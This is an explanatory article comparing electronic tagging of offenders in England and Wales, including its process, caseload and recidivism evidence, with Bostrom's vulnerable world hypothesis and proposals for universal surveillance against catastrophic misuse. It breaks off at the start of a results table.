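# What electronic monitoring of offenders shows about surveillance proposals for preventing catastrophic misuse

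## What is electronic monitoring of offenders, and how does it work?

Electronic monitoring, usually called tagging, uses a worn device to check remotely whether a person is obeying court, prison or immigration conditions. It is probably the longest-running and best-measured programme in which democratic states monitor individuals continuously. The philosopher Nick Bostrom names the ankle tag as a forerunner of the device he imagines in his well-known sketch of universal surveillance as a defence against mass killing.

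Tagging is well documented in England and Wales, where officials publish regular counts and auditors have examined the system in detail. The Ministry of Justice's *Electronic monitoring caseload* counts 27,496 people with monitoring equipment on 30 September 2026. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, gives the fullest account of who does what in its report to Parliament, *Electronic monitoring* (2026).

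### Where tagging came from

The inventors of the first devices wanted to help the people who wore them. Ralph Schwitzgebel, a researcher at Harvard, designed a prototype in 1964 with the engineer William Hurd. Schwitzgebel and his twin brother Robert, a psychologist who later built his own version in California, eventually took the surname Gable. They looked back on the project four decades later in *Electronic Monitoring*. Young offenders carried transceivers around a few neighbourhoods fitted with repeater stations. When a transceiver activated a station, the wearer's position appeared on a lighted map at the base. The researchers paired this with rewards. A youth who turned up only 45 minutes late for a paid interview might get a five-dollar bonus, and one probationer rode to his job at a petrol station in a donated limousine for two days. In an early paper, *Issues in the Use of an Electronic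 Rehabilitation System with Chronic Recidivists*, Schwitzgebel presented such technology as a possible alternative to prison, with hazards as well as benefits.

Few people took up the idea until 1983, when Jack Love, a judge in Albuquerque, New Mexico, was looking for a way to keep someone out of jail. He persuaded a computer salesman, Michael Goss, to develop a system for a handful of offenders, and a second programme followed in Florida. Gable and Gable report that 21 US states had programmes by 1987, with just over 900 people on them. They credit the growth to crowded prisons and to digital telephone networks, which made the equipment cheaper and easier to connect. The National Institute of Corrections' *GPS Monitoring Practices in Community Supervision* (2016) links the revival to a more punitive model than the original, in which the devices mainly served to confine people to their homes.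 It dates the arrival of radio-frequency tags in all 50 states to 1990.

England and Wales launched tagging nationally in 1999, for curfews only. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Technical note* (2026), satellite (GPS) tags followed from November 2018, alcohol tags from October 2020 in Wales and March 2021 in England, and devices that people carry rather than wear from November 2022. More is now expected of tagging too. The Criminal Justice Joint Inspectorates' *Electronic monitoring in practice* (October 2026) lists aims it is expected to support, including public protection, victim safety, rehabilitation and compliance. Meanwhile, prisons are badly overcrowded and the courts need alternatives to custody.

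### What the devices can and cannot sense

The simplest device is the radio-frequency curfew tag, a transmitter worn on the ankle. A base unit in the wearer's home picks up the signal when the tag is in range and passes the information to a monitoring centre. Staff can tell only whether the tag is at the address during the curfew. They can't tell where the wearer goes when he leaves or what he does at home.

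A GPS tag records the wearer's movements around the clock, so a court or prison can set conditions that a curfew tag could not check, such as staying out of an exclusion zone around a victim's street or attending a course. It also allows "trail monitoring", a continuous record of where the person has been. According to the College of Policing's *Electronic monitoring of offenders*, some devices transmit in real time and others with a delay. If there is a delay, staff may find out about a forbidden visit only after it is over. The trail also does not show whom the wearer met or what he was carrying.

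Alcohol tags measure alcohol in sweat. Courts in England and Wales can ban a person from drinking for up to 120 days if the crime was alcohol-related, and people leaving prison may face a ban or a limit on how much they drink. The alcohol readings don't show where the wearer is, so someone who must also keep a curfew needs location or curfew monitoring too.

The non-fitted device, which only the immigration authorities use, has no strap. The person carries it and periodically proves their identity with a biometric check, but nothing physically prevents them from leaving it behind between checks.

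GPS is now the most common technology. In March 2026, 57% of monitored people had a GPS or non-fitted device, 31% had a curfew tag and 18% had an alcohol tag, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Electronic Monitoring Statistics Publication, England and Wales* (2026). The shares add up to more than 100% because some people have more than one type of device.

None of these devices can detect intention. A GPS tag can show that a man was at a bus stop at ten past eight, but not whether he was on his way to work or to commit a burglary. Courts and prisons therefore turn a worry about what someone might do into a rule about place, time or drink, which a sensor can check. People have to judge the rest. HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Electronic monitoring* (2026), a desk aid for probation staff, prompts them to ask what the data add to their understanding of a person's behaviour and risk, and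 whether the data confirm or challenge what they are being told.

### From order to removal

In an invented case, a court convicts a man called Mark of theft and gives him a community order, a sentence he serves outside prison. He must wear a radio-frequency tag and obey a curfew that keeps him in his flat from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. The steps and figures that follow come from the National Audit Office.

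The court creates the order and sends it to Serco, the private company that fits the tags and runs the monitoring. Court staff type orders by hand, often during a live hearing, and HM Prison and Probation Service, the government agency that oversees the contracts, estimates that one order in four contains an error.

A Serco officer then visits the flat to fit the tag and set up the base unit. A second company, Allied Universal Electronic Monitoring, supplies the equipment and the monitoring system. Serco's target is to make two attempts to fit the tag by midnight on the day after it receives the order. In 2025, only 45% of adults had a tag on after the standard two attempts, and the figure rose to 62% in the first four months of 2026. Some people were out and some refused. Other visits failed because the order arrived late or gave the wrong address.

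Suppose Mark is at home when the officer calls. For several weeks, his tag and base unit send routine signals to Serco's monitoring centre, which operates day and night. Then, one Monday, he goes out at 9 p.m. and returns at 11. The base unit loses contact with the tag, and the system generates an alert. Serco's staff have to review every alert, so one of them checks Mark's record to see whether he appears to have broken the curfew.

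Under its contract, Serco counts breaches over 24-hour periods that begin at 7 a.m., so Mark's absence belongs to the period that ends on Tuesday morning. Serco must notify the probation service by 10 a.m. on Tuesday. It then has until noon on Wednesday, 39 hours after Mark left his flat, to send a "breach pack", the evidence that officials use to decide what to do. Depending on the time of the breach, this limit is between 29 and 53 hours, though in February 2026 Serco was sending packs within 20 hours of an alert on average. Some people the auditors interviewed had assumed that a breach would bring an immediate response.

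Because Mark is serving a court sentence, his probation officer is responsible for responding. The officer can talk to him about it, change the conditions, issue a formal warning or send him back to court. Time limits for this stage are largely undefined, though national guidance tells administrative staff to prompt the officer if no outcome is recorded within five days. If Mark were on bail, the police would have to respond, and they have no target time either.

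When the order expires, Serco comes back to remove the tag and collect the equipment. It recovers only about 60% of devices.

Mark can physically leave his flat whenever he likes. The tag makes it likely that somebody will find out, usually after he has come home. Any restraint tagging puts on someone like him therefore has to come from what he expects to happen afterwards.

### Who wears a tag

"Offender monitoring" is slightly misleading, since a third of the people on tags in England and Wales are waiting for a hearing or trial. For each legal group, the National Audit Office sets out which body requests the tag and which responds to a breach, and the Ministry of Justice's caseload figures show the group's size on 30 September 2026.

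| Group | Who requests the tag | Who responds to a breach | People | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-release: people who have left prison under conditions | Prison or Parole Board | Probation | 10,290 | 37% |
| Court bail: people awaiting a hearing or trial | Courts | Police | 9,060 | 33% |
| Immigration: people on immigration bail, including foreign offenders facing deportation | Home Office | Home Office | 4,041 | 15% |
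| Court sentence: people on community or suspended sentences | Courts | Probation | 4,003 | 15% |
| "Specials": a small high-risk group | Prison and Home Office | Probation, police and Home Office | 102 | under 0.5% |

Mark's group is one of the smaller ones, and tagging is also rare among people with sentences like his. In mid-2025, 3% of people on court orders had a tag, according to *Electronic Monitoring* (Gormley and Hamilton, 2025).

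The specials are the closest match to the people a system against mass killing would be meant to find. They include terrorism cases, some serious organised crime cases, and other offenders whom officials judge to pose a high or very high risk of serious harm. Serco's contract requires it to respond faster to their breaches. But there are about a hundred of them, and they are on the list because the authorities already know who they are.

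The totals are slightly uncertain because they come from the suppliers' records, which can stay active after monitoring ends. In June 2026 officials closed expired orders that were still active on the database and removed expired cases in which the equipment had not transmitted for more than 14 days. The caseload fell by 3%, and Solicitor News' *Electronic tagging numbers drop after data clean-up reveals expired monitoring orders* attributes the fall to the clean-up rather than to reduced use of tags.

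### Alerts, breaches and false alarms

Alerts, breaches and false alarms are easily confused. An alert is an automatic signal that a condition may have been broken or that the equipment has a problem. A breach is an actual failure to obey a condition. A false alarm is an alert, or any other flag, about a person who has not done what the system looks for and is not preparing to do it. On Monday evening, there was both an alert and a breach in Mark's case. If his base unit had failed while he was asleep, the alert would have been a false alarm, because there would have been no breach.

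Alarms can be unhelpful for quite different reasons, and better technology would cure only some of them.

The most familiar errors come from equipment, such as dead batteries and dropped signals. Gable and Gable add less obvious causes from the era of landlines, such as a relative switching on an advanced calling feature on the family telephone. They also mention clerical errors, in which a staff member forgets to enter an approved schedule change and the computer records a permitted absence as a violation. In 2013, reporters in Wisconsin found that false alerts and lost signals had sent people to jail who had not violated their terms, according to Wisconsin Watch's *Electronic monitoring pioneer wants less punishment more reward* (2018).

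A true but trivial breach is a different problem from a false alarm. If Mark gets home at four minutes past seven because his bus was late, the alert is correct, but it still takes up somebody's time. More accurate sensors would, if anything, catch more such cases, so someone has to decide which breaches matter. London's Metropolitan Police appears to have done this in the autumn of 2026. Black Country Radio's *Police to reduce enforcement of minor tag breaches* reports that the force is cutting back enforcement because of pressure on its resources and the early release of prisoners.

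The remaining problem is that someone can draw the wrong conclusion about a person's plans even when the equipment works and the data are right. Gable and Gable come close to discussing this when they recommend stepping in early in the sequence of events that usually leads a particular offender to crime, for example when he gets on the bus downtown rather than when he reaches the amusement arcade. That might work for a probation officer who knows the man and his habits, but the same data about anyone else on the bus would mean nothing.

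Ordinary tagging probably produces few errors of this last sort, because an alert depends on a written condition that is a question of fact, such as whether Mark was at home at 9 p.m. A system that watched everybody for signs of a planned mass killing would have no curfew to check them against, so most of its alerts would have to be guesses about what people intend.

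## What do proposals for universal surveillance against catastrophe say?

Mark's tag checks whether one man is following one written rule. The best-known proposal for watching everybody responds to a different worry, that a future invention might let almost anyone kill millions of people. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks how civilisation could survive such an invention, and his answer includes a device he presents as a successor to the ankle tag.

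### The argument

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks no one has drawn a black one yet because of luck rather than good policy.

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history, "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. The physicist Leo Szilard could not have known this when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If some glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough, the secret would have come out sooner or later, and any science student could have built a bomb. Bostrom expects that many cities would have been destroyed.

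Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his name for roughly the world as it is, in which states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people and governments have a wide range of motives. He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. As a share of humanity, 15% is more than double the combined death toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu.

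Watching individuals would not help with every black ball. Some would tempt governments to strike first in a war, and Bostrom thinks stronger control at home could make that problem worse. Surveillance is central to what he calls a Type-1 vulnerability, where destruction becomes too easy for individuals or small groups. His case for it has four steps:

1. Technology may let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction.
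2. Some people would use it, and no threat of punishment would deter them.
3. Controlling information, restricting materials and threatening punishment are not general solutions.
4. States would therefore need to catch, with extremely high reliability, anyone who starts preparing an attack.

On the first step, Bostrom weighs how easy an attack is against how much damage it does. He thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but that civilisation would probably fall within a few years if the same five could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions. He leaves open whether such a technology could be discovered, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it couldn't.

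The people in the second step are the "apocalyptic residual", those who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom lists ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusions and curiosity as possible motives. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. The figure is a guess based on how much people vary, not on surveys or crime statistics, though he points out that Al-Qaeda and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

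Bostrom thinks that shrinking the residual instead of watching everyone would help less than it seems, because nobody knows whether a given black ball would require one willing person or thousands. He treats each factor of ten in that number as about equally likely. Halving the residual moves it by only 0.3 of a factor of ten (the base-10 logarithm of 2). If the possible requirements span three factors of ten, halving rules out a tenth of that span, and if they span six, a twentieth. This fits his estimate that halving the residual might cut the risk by 5% or 10%.

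As for the third step, censorship fails when other scientists can rediscover the secret. Szilard also faced a dilemma in trying to persuade his colleagues not to publish, because explaining why would have spread the dangerous idea. Restricting materials works well for plutonium but badly for glass and batteries. Punishment deters only people who mind being punished. Bostrom doesn't dismiss these measures, and he calls restricting materials "a great way" to deal with some threats, but he argues that each measure fails to protect against some black balls.

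The fourth step is harder to accept, because surveillance might also leave some cases uncovered. Bostrom says the feasibility of surveillance depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether anyone can distinguish them from behaviour that nobody wants to ban. He thinks states could handle a considerable part of the Type-1 range by making full use of existing technology. But if the preparations take an afternoon, or look just like ordinary laboratory work, surveillance is a partial solution like the others. Coverage would also have to be worldwide, since a pathogen released in one unwatched country could kill people everywhere. Bostrom therefore pairs preventive policing with global governance strong enough to compel reluctant states.

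### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon", in which people wear surveillance equipment around their necks, to show what intensive surveillance might look like. The original Panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Surveillance Ethics*, George Orwell extended the idea to a whole society in *1984* by putting two-way telescreens in homes, streets and workplaces.

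In Bostrom's scenario, everybody wears a "freedom tag", a pendant with microphones and cameras pointing in several directions. He lists its more limited forerunners: the ankle tag used as an alternative to prison, police body cameras, the trackers some parents give their children, and the mobile phone. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI systems classify what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. People may take it off only in places with adequate sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles.

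If the AI detects something suspicious, it relays the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag to ask for an explanation or a better view, or can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Arrest or some other penalty comes only if the wearer ignores repeated warnings. The sequence is much like Serco's, except that the officer can intervene during the event.

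To protect privacy, software in the sketch blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and name tags until investigators need them. Both AI and human supervisors watch the freedom officers for abuse. In a footnote, Bostrom suggests showing an anonymised clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens and giving the authorities the original if at least ten think it deserves a closer look. Another footnote describes a much smaller version, in which only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tag. That would be closer to existing tagging, and to the "specials" in particular, but it would miss anyone the authorities had no reason to list.

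Bostrom thinks all this may soon be affordable, at perhaps $140 per person per year, and that societies might end up with something similar without deciding to. AI has since made part of it more realistic. Police once had good reason not to read the phone records of everyone in Los Angeles after each murder, because most of the work would have been wasted. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, an essay on the rationalist forum LessWrong, starts from this example and considers what changes if language models can do the reading for pennies. Cheap reading helps most when investigators already know which crime they are investigating.

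### How far Bostrom goes

Bostrom's stated case for surveillance is limited, though readers can easily take his passage on the deliberately Orwellian "freedom tag" as a joke or a blueprint. In his account, the case is only as strong as the probability that the hypothesis is true, and it covers only acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. He writes that he will say "almost nothing about the potential downsides", because he considers them well known, and he offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments. He recommends starting with partial measures, such as closer oversight of biology laboratories and of companies that make DNA.

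Bostrom's opening summary is blunter, telling policymakers that a general capacity to deal with inventions of this type "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks such a system could be immensely counterproductive, but he defends Bostrom against critics who have misunderstood him. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković reads Bostrom as arguing that the measures would raise the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the threat.

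That defence is less convincing on timing. Bostrom argues that a vulnerability might appear with only days or hours of warning, perhaps because a blogger has noticed a dangerous use for a published result, whereas a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He accepts that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", even if nobody intended to switch the system on. A society that did this would take on that risk before it knew whether the threat was real.

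### What an ankle tag does not have to do

A freedom tag would need to infer that someone is preparing an attack, whereas Mark's tag only has to register whether he is at home. Each step towards a mass killing may be legal. Scientists buy equipment, read papers and grow bacteria as part of their work, and the system would have to pick out the rare person doing these things in order to kill people.

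Surveillance meant to prevent catastrophe would also have to cover everyone. Authorities choose who wears an ankle tag, yet Serco's first attempts to fit one often fail. A person planning mass murder might have no criminal record and good reason to avoid the fitter.

Universal surveillance would also have to work faster than electronic monitoring. Serco may take more than a day to send its evidence of a breach, which is tolerable for a missed curfew. Freedom officers would have to understand what they were seeing and get somebody to the scene before the attacker finished. A year-long laboratory project leaves time for that, but it would be much harder in Bostrom's extreme case, in which a person builds a thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon.

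The system would also have to stop almost everyone who tried to use a black-ball technology. If 8,000 people tried and the system stopped 99.9% of them, eight would get through. Civilisation might survive if each of them destroyed a city, but if the weapon were a pathogen capable of killing billions, one person would be enough to devastate it. A tag restrains someone like Mark by deterring him, but the apocalyptic residual consists of people on whom deterrence does not work, so someone has to physically stop them.

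### Objections and possible answers

Hardly anyone wants to destroy civilisation, and those who do may not be very competent. Bostrom can answer that competence matters less as a technology gets easier to use, and that for the worst technologies a single person is too many. But the number of people willing to cause mass destruction matters a lot in his leading example, "easy nukes", where civilisation is devastated because hundreds of people would each destroy at least one city. If the true rate were one in a billion instead of one in a million, there would be about eight such people, and the example would no longer describe a vulnerable world. The argument would then depend on weapons that let one person, or a handful, kill on a global scale.

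Surveillance might also create more people who want to use destructive technologies. Ćirković calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the residual, so creeping surveillance could enlarge the group it is meant to stop. His main illustration is fictional, though he also draws on a literature about the nihilism of totalitarian movements. By Bostrom's reasoning about halving the residual, doubling it might raise the existing risk by only about 5% or 10%. An effective surveillance system could offset that increase, but an unreliable one might leave the world more dangerous than before.

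Another objection is that defences may keep pace. Vaccines, protective equipment and better air filtration could make an engineered pathogen much less deadly. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that whether something causes a pandemic depends partly on the immune systems it meets. He calls the rough opposite of Bostrom's view the "Friendly World Hypothesis", but warns against assuming that it is true. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants might never have seen a fire, but once they learned enough chemistry, one of them could start a fire that consumed both the sand and the air. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but the example shows how a civilisation could be vulnerable for a long time without suspecting it.

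Bostrom agrees that protective technologies should come first where possible and supports speeding them up, but he argues that some threats may have no adequate defence, or may arrive before the defence is ready. This is partly true by definition, since a technology that ordinary defences could handle would not be a black ball. The underlying disagreement is about how likely black balls are to exist, and neither side has a good way to measure that.

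Ćirković would rather have researchers map possible technologies and how they depend on each other, so that they can identify the dangerous ones and avoid developing them. He argues that this doesn't require complete knowledge, just as a good car mechanic can find a fault without knowing every part. Bostrom would probably reply that risk assessment only helps if it leads to some other countermeasure, and that it can itself spread dangerous knowledge, including to people who would use it to destroy civilization.

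The most serious objection, which Bostrom himself raises, is that surveillance could make tyranny permanent. Rulers could use it to prevent rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to impose its views on everyone else. Elections and courts offer some protection, but Königs (2022), in *Government Surveillance, Privacy, and Legitimacy*, warns that even established democracies might decay and leave their surveillance powers to a worse government. He also argues that it would be irrational to object to surveillance in an imagined state where officials never misuse the data and never could. His point about decay is a reason to doubt that any real state could guarantee this.

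Bostrom has two answers. The first is that a careful project begun in calm times might pre-empt a more dangerous one begun in a panic, and so reduce the overall risk of tyranny. The second is that even if it did not, some added risk might be worth accepting in exchange for protection against Type-1 threats. The first answer assumes that somebody would otherwise build the more dangerous project. The second requires comparing the chance of a black ball with the chance of lasting oppression, and Bostrom gives no number for either.

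A world government would make the problem worse because it would be a single point of failure. If an extreme ideology captured one state, people elsewhere could still show that there was a better way to live. Bostrom accepts that if such an ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress". The system can't simply leave some countries unwatched, because that would reopen the gap it is meant to close. As one safeguard, he suggests requiring permission from several independent bodies before the system can operate. That would make abuse harder, but each extra permission could also delay the response to an emergency.

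States might be unable to carry out universal surveillance anyway. Torres (2019) argues in *Superintelligence and the future of governance* that the technologies that give individuals new destructive power also weaken the state's ability to enforce the law. Torres sees only one plausible solution, a world order run by a friendly superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people that reliably acts in their interests. This would avoid the need to trust a human-run world government, but it would require building an AI that could be trusted to govern.

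### Can surveillance reveal less?

Some writers accept that more surveillance may become necessary and look for ways to make it less intrusive. In a talk at an effective altruism conference, Garfinkel (2018) gave the example of a police officer who wants to know whether a bag contains a bomb. If the officer opens the bag, he sees everything in it, whereas a sniffer dog that never makes mistakes would reveal only whether there is a bomb. The owner can also tell that the officer used a dog and whether it barked. Software could screen data in a similar way, so that people see only the small part that matters.

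Cryptography can help as well. Suppose someone robs three banks, and the police want to know which phones were near all three. The usual method is to collect tens of thousands of people's records and search them. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their data. With it, the police could learn only the numbers that appear in the records from all three locations. Garfinkel believes the Estonian government has used a related method to find tax fraud without collecting companies' private accounts. A zero-knowledge proof could let an agency prove that it is following an approved procedure without publishing the details.

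These methods work best when the question is precise. A dog can smell explosives, and a computer can find a number that appears on three lists, but neither method can tell whether someone is planning a massacre. To judge that from a person's gestures and surroundings, the AI in a freedom tag would have to analyse nearly everything they did, and each mistaken flag would show an officer footage of an innocent person's life. The cryptography could still limit who sees the footage and make misuse easier to detect.

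Nielsen sets a more ambitious goal, "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are now. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, since a mathematical proof about the real world is impossible. He is encouraged that most existing surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, because it suggests designers have left obvious improvements untried. He offers no design and is very reluctant to accept Bostrom's version.

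### Who actually advocates it?

Königs describes wholesale endorsements of government surveillance as the exception and names two. In one of them, J. S. Taylor argued in 2005 that the state should watch all its citizens "at all times and in all places". As Königs presents it, Taylor's argument is about ordinary law enforcement and holds that because the police may already gather information about past events, the state may record everything in case they need it.

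The other is *Unfit for the Future*, a 2012 book by the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who do appeal to weapons of mass destruction. Andersson (2014), in *Moral enhancement won't work*, quotes their view that people's natural moral psychology does not equip them for the problems of modern life. Their best-known remedy is to improve human morality biomedically, but they also reject a common objection to surveillance. In *The Irrelevance of a Moral Right to Privacy for Biomedical Moral Enhancement*, they deny that anyone has a moral right to stop others from learning things about them. They argue that an all-knowing and morally perfect God would not wrong people by knowing everything about them, though how someone gets or uses such information can be wrong.

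They still allow for legal rights to privacy. A state may ban stalking, for example, because a person who follows someone for a long time probably means them harm. A similar argument could be made about a government that follows everyone, so their argument does not by itself justify a freedom tag.

Torres has taken more than one position on mass surveillance. In the outline of a podcast interview, *Torres on existential risk, omnicidal agents and superintelligence*, Torres makes the case for it, then turns to false positives and dystopian government, and ends with benevolent superintelligence. Bostrom gives no overall verdict, Garfinkel wants to reduce the conflict between privacy and security, and Nielsen suspects there are other ways to prevent catastrophe.

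Bostrom's two fears also appear together in more recent work on AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, lists bioweapons and drone swarms among the coming challenges, along with the danger that whoever controls superintelligence might seize power. An AI system that watched everyone might help guard against the weapons, but control of it would also be very useful to anyone attempting a takeover.

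## Does tagging reduce crime?

Researchers have studied for more than three decades whether people who wear ankle tags commit fewer crimes. The best recent evidence suggests that many do, with offending rates several percentage points lower, at least while the tag is on. It is less clear how much of that difference is due to the tag.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

Judges choose which offenders to tag. If they tag those with jobs and supportive families and send the rest to prison, the tagged group will reoffend less even if the tags do nothing. Henneguelle, Monnery and Kensey (2016), in *Better at Home than in Prison?*, measured this problem in France, where courts let some offenders serve short prison sentences at home on a tag. After five years, the tagged group's reconviction rate was 14 to 15 percentage points below that of the prisoners. The gap fell to 8 or 9 points when the researchers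 allowed for recorded differences between the groups. It fell to 6 or 7 when they also allowed for unrecorded differences that judges could see, such as motivation, so more than half of the apparent benefit came from the judges' choices.

Selection can also make tags look less effective than they are. *Criminal Recidivism after Prison and Electronic Monitoring* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2013) discusses a programme in the US state of Georgia that tagged violent offenders who would otherwise have left prison without a tag. The tagged offenders reoffended about as often as untagged violent offenders. But if officials had picked the more dangerous people for tagging, similar reoffending rates could mean that the tags helped.

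The answer also depends on whether the wearer would otherwise have been in prison, on ordinary probation, or unsupervised. Tagging could work better than prison, if prison makes people more likely to reoffend, and still add nothing to probation. Under universal surveillance, nearly all the wearers would otherwise be unsupervised, and the research covers the comparison between tagging and no supervision least.

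### Pooling the studies

Belur, Thornton and colleagues (2020), in *A systematic review of the effectiveness of the electronic monitoring of offenders*, found 34 studies that met their standards and could combine the results of 18. On average the results favoured tagging, but they varied so much that the conclusion depended on the measure. The benefit was statistically significant (chance alone would rarely produce it) in studies of how soon people reoffended, but not in studies that only counted how many people did.

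The effect of tagging also varies between groups, which the average doesn't show. Sinclair and McAlonan (2025), in *Impact Evaluation of the Acquisitive Crime Electronic Monitoring Project*, list the review's odds ratios, which are the odds of reoffending without a tag divided by the odds with one. A ratio above 1 means the odds of reoffending are lower with a tag. The last column below applies each ratio to an imaginary group in which 40% of people would reoffend without a tag.

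| Who wore the tag | Odds ratio | Confidence interval | Reoffending with a tag, if 40% without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex offenders | 2.41 | 1.66 to 3.49 | 22% |
| People tagged instead of going to prison | 1.41 | 1.08 to 1.85 | 32% |
| People leaving prison | 1.46 | 0.83 to 2.56 | 31% |
| People awaiting sentence | 0.88 | 0.52 to 1.48 | 43% |
| "High-risk" offenders | 1.03 | 0.54 to 2.10 | 39% |

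Only the results for sex offenders and for people who avoided prison are statistically significant. The estimate for people leaving prison is just as favourable but much less certain, so it doesn't show that tags fail after release. The best estimate for high-risk offenders is almost no effect, which is more discouraging because these are the people the authorities most want to control. The apparently impressive result for sex offenders may rest on very little evidence. The College of Policing, summarising an earlier version of the review, counts only three studies behind it.

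That earlier version pooled 17 studies. Four showed a significant fall in reoffending, two showed a significant rise, and the other 11 showed no significant change. Neither the type of tag (radio or GPS) nor how long people wore it made a difference.

Few of these studies had strong designs, and only two of the 18 in the later version assigned tags at random. In *Assessing the effectiveness of Radio Frequency Electronic Monitoring*, Brunton-Smith (2025) counts 24 different studies across this review and three older ones, and only four of those studies had more than 1,000 participants. A small study can easily miss an effect of a few percentage points, which is about the size of the effect that larger recent studies have found.

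### Tagging instead of prison

Di Tella and Schargrodsky compared tagging with prison in the province of Buenos Aires, where a lottery decided which judge was on duty when the police arrested someone. Some judges often let people await trial at home on a tag and others never did, so two similar robbers could end up at home or in an overcrowded prison depending on the week of their arrest. This let the researchers separate the effect of the tag from differences between the people judges chose to tag and those they sent to prison.

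In the raw figures, police later rearrested 22% of former prisoners and 13% of people who had worn tags, according to a summary of the same study. The comparison based on the judges showed a larger fall of 11 to 16 percentage points, or about half. Of the 386 tagged men in the records, 58% were accused of aggravated robbery and 8% of homicide. The tag came without any training or treatment programme that might explain the result.

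The main reason for caution is that the alternative to tagging was prison, in conditions so bad that almost anything might have been better. Prisons in Buenos Aires were violent and filthy, and investigators found at least one case of people held in a container without ventilation or sanitation. Henneguelle and colleagues add that everyone in the tagged group had already spent time in jail, and that they wore the tags for over a year on average, much longer than is usual in Europe.

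The French study avoids some of these problems because its tagged offenders served their whole sentence at home. Four courts tried tagging in 2000 and 2001, and others took it up over the following years, so similar offenders had different chances of getting a tag depending on where and when a court dealt with them. The estimated fall of 6 or 7 percentage points cited above amounts to a 9% to 11% reduction in the reconviction rate. Officials chose the pilot courts partly because their judges liked the idea, but these courts resembled the others in reoffending, prison crowding and crime trends.

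Williams and Weatherburn (2019) again relied on the near-random assignment of judges in *Can Electronic Monitoring Reduce Reoffending?*, a working paper on New South Wales. Tagging reduced the share of offenders who reoffended within two years from 58% to 42%, and from 64% to 21% among those under 30. In the published version (2022), they put the reduction at 22 percentage points after five years and 11 after ten. The programme took only non-violent offenders with sentences of up to 18 months. They had to give up alcohol and illegal drugs, take random tests and accept visits at home and elsewhere, and staff often required them to work, train or look for a job. Because tagging was combined with these other conditions, the study can't show how well it would have worked alone.

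Sweden provides a much larger natural experiment. From 1997, people with prison sentences of up to three months could apply to serve them at home wearing an electronic tag. *The Effects of Electronic Monitoring on Offenders and their Families* (Grenet, Grönqvist and Niknami, 2024) compares the change in this group's outcomes with the change for people serving 4 to 12 months, who could not apply. The reform cut the share rearrested within three years by 4.7% and the share reconvicted by 2.2%. These are relative changes, so they are very small compared with the Australian result.

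But these figures are for the effect of being eligible for a tag, and many eligible people never wore one. The reform lowered the imprisonment rate by about 30 percentage points. If it affected only the people it kept out of prison, their rearrests would have fallen by about 15%, roughly three times the fall among everyone eligible. That would be close to the result from Norway, where Andersen and Telle (2016), in *Electronic monitoring and recidivism*, studied a programme introduced in different counties at different times from 2008. *Better out than in?* reports that reoffending fell by about 15% over two years under the same programme.

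Grenet and colleagues also describe an unpublished study by Rivera (2023) of people awaiting trial in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. Compared with detention, tagging led to more minor misconduct before trial but less reoffending later. The increase in misconduct is unsurprising, since people have more opportunity for it at home than in a cell.

We can be fairly confident that many offenders do better at home on a tag than in prison, but the tag may not be the reason. They might have done about as well if a judge had sent them home without one. The Argentine researchers also counted rearrests after the tags had come off, so their finding concerns the lasting effects of two kinds of custody and provides little evidence about how people behave while they are being monitored.

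### Tagging on top of ordinary supervision

The more useful comparison for surveillance proposals is between people on a tag and similar people living in the community without one. Brunton-Smith made this comparison for curfew tags in England and Wales, in an evaluation for the Ministry of Justice. The main analysis covers about 16,000 people who began community orders or suspended sentences with a tagged curfew between April 2016 and March 2017. It matches each of them on recorded characteristics, such as criminal history, with someone whose sentence did not include a tag.

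In a companion report, Brunton-Smith used court reconvictions from 2014 to 2018 to separate the period when people were usually wearing the tag from the time afterward. The tagged period was 83 days for community orders and 140 days for suspended sentences.

| Outcome | Community order: tag | Community order: no tag | Suspended sentence: tag | Suspended sentence: no tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
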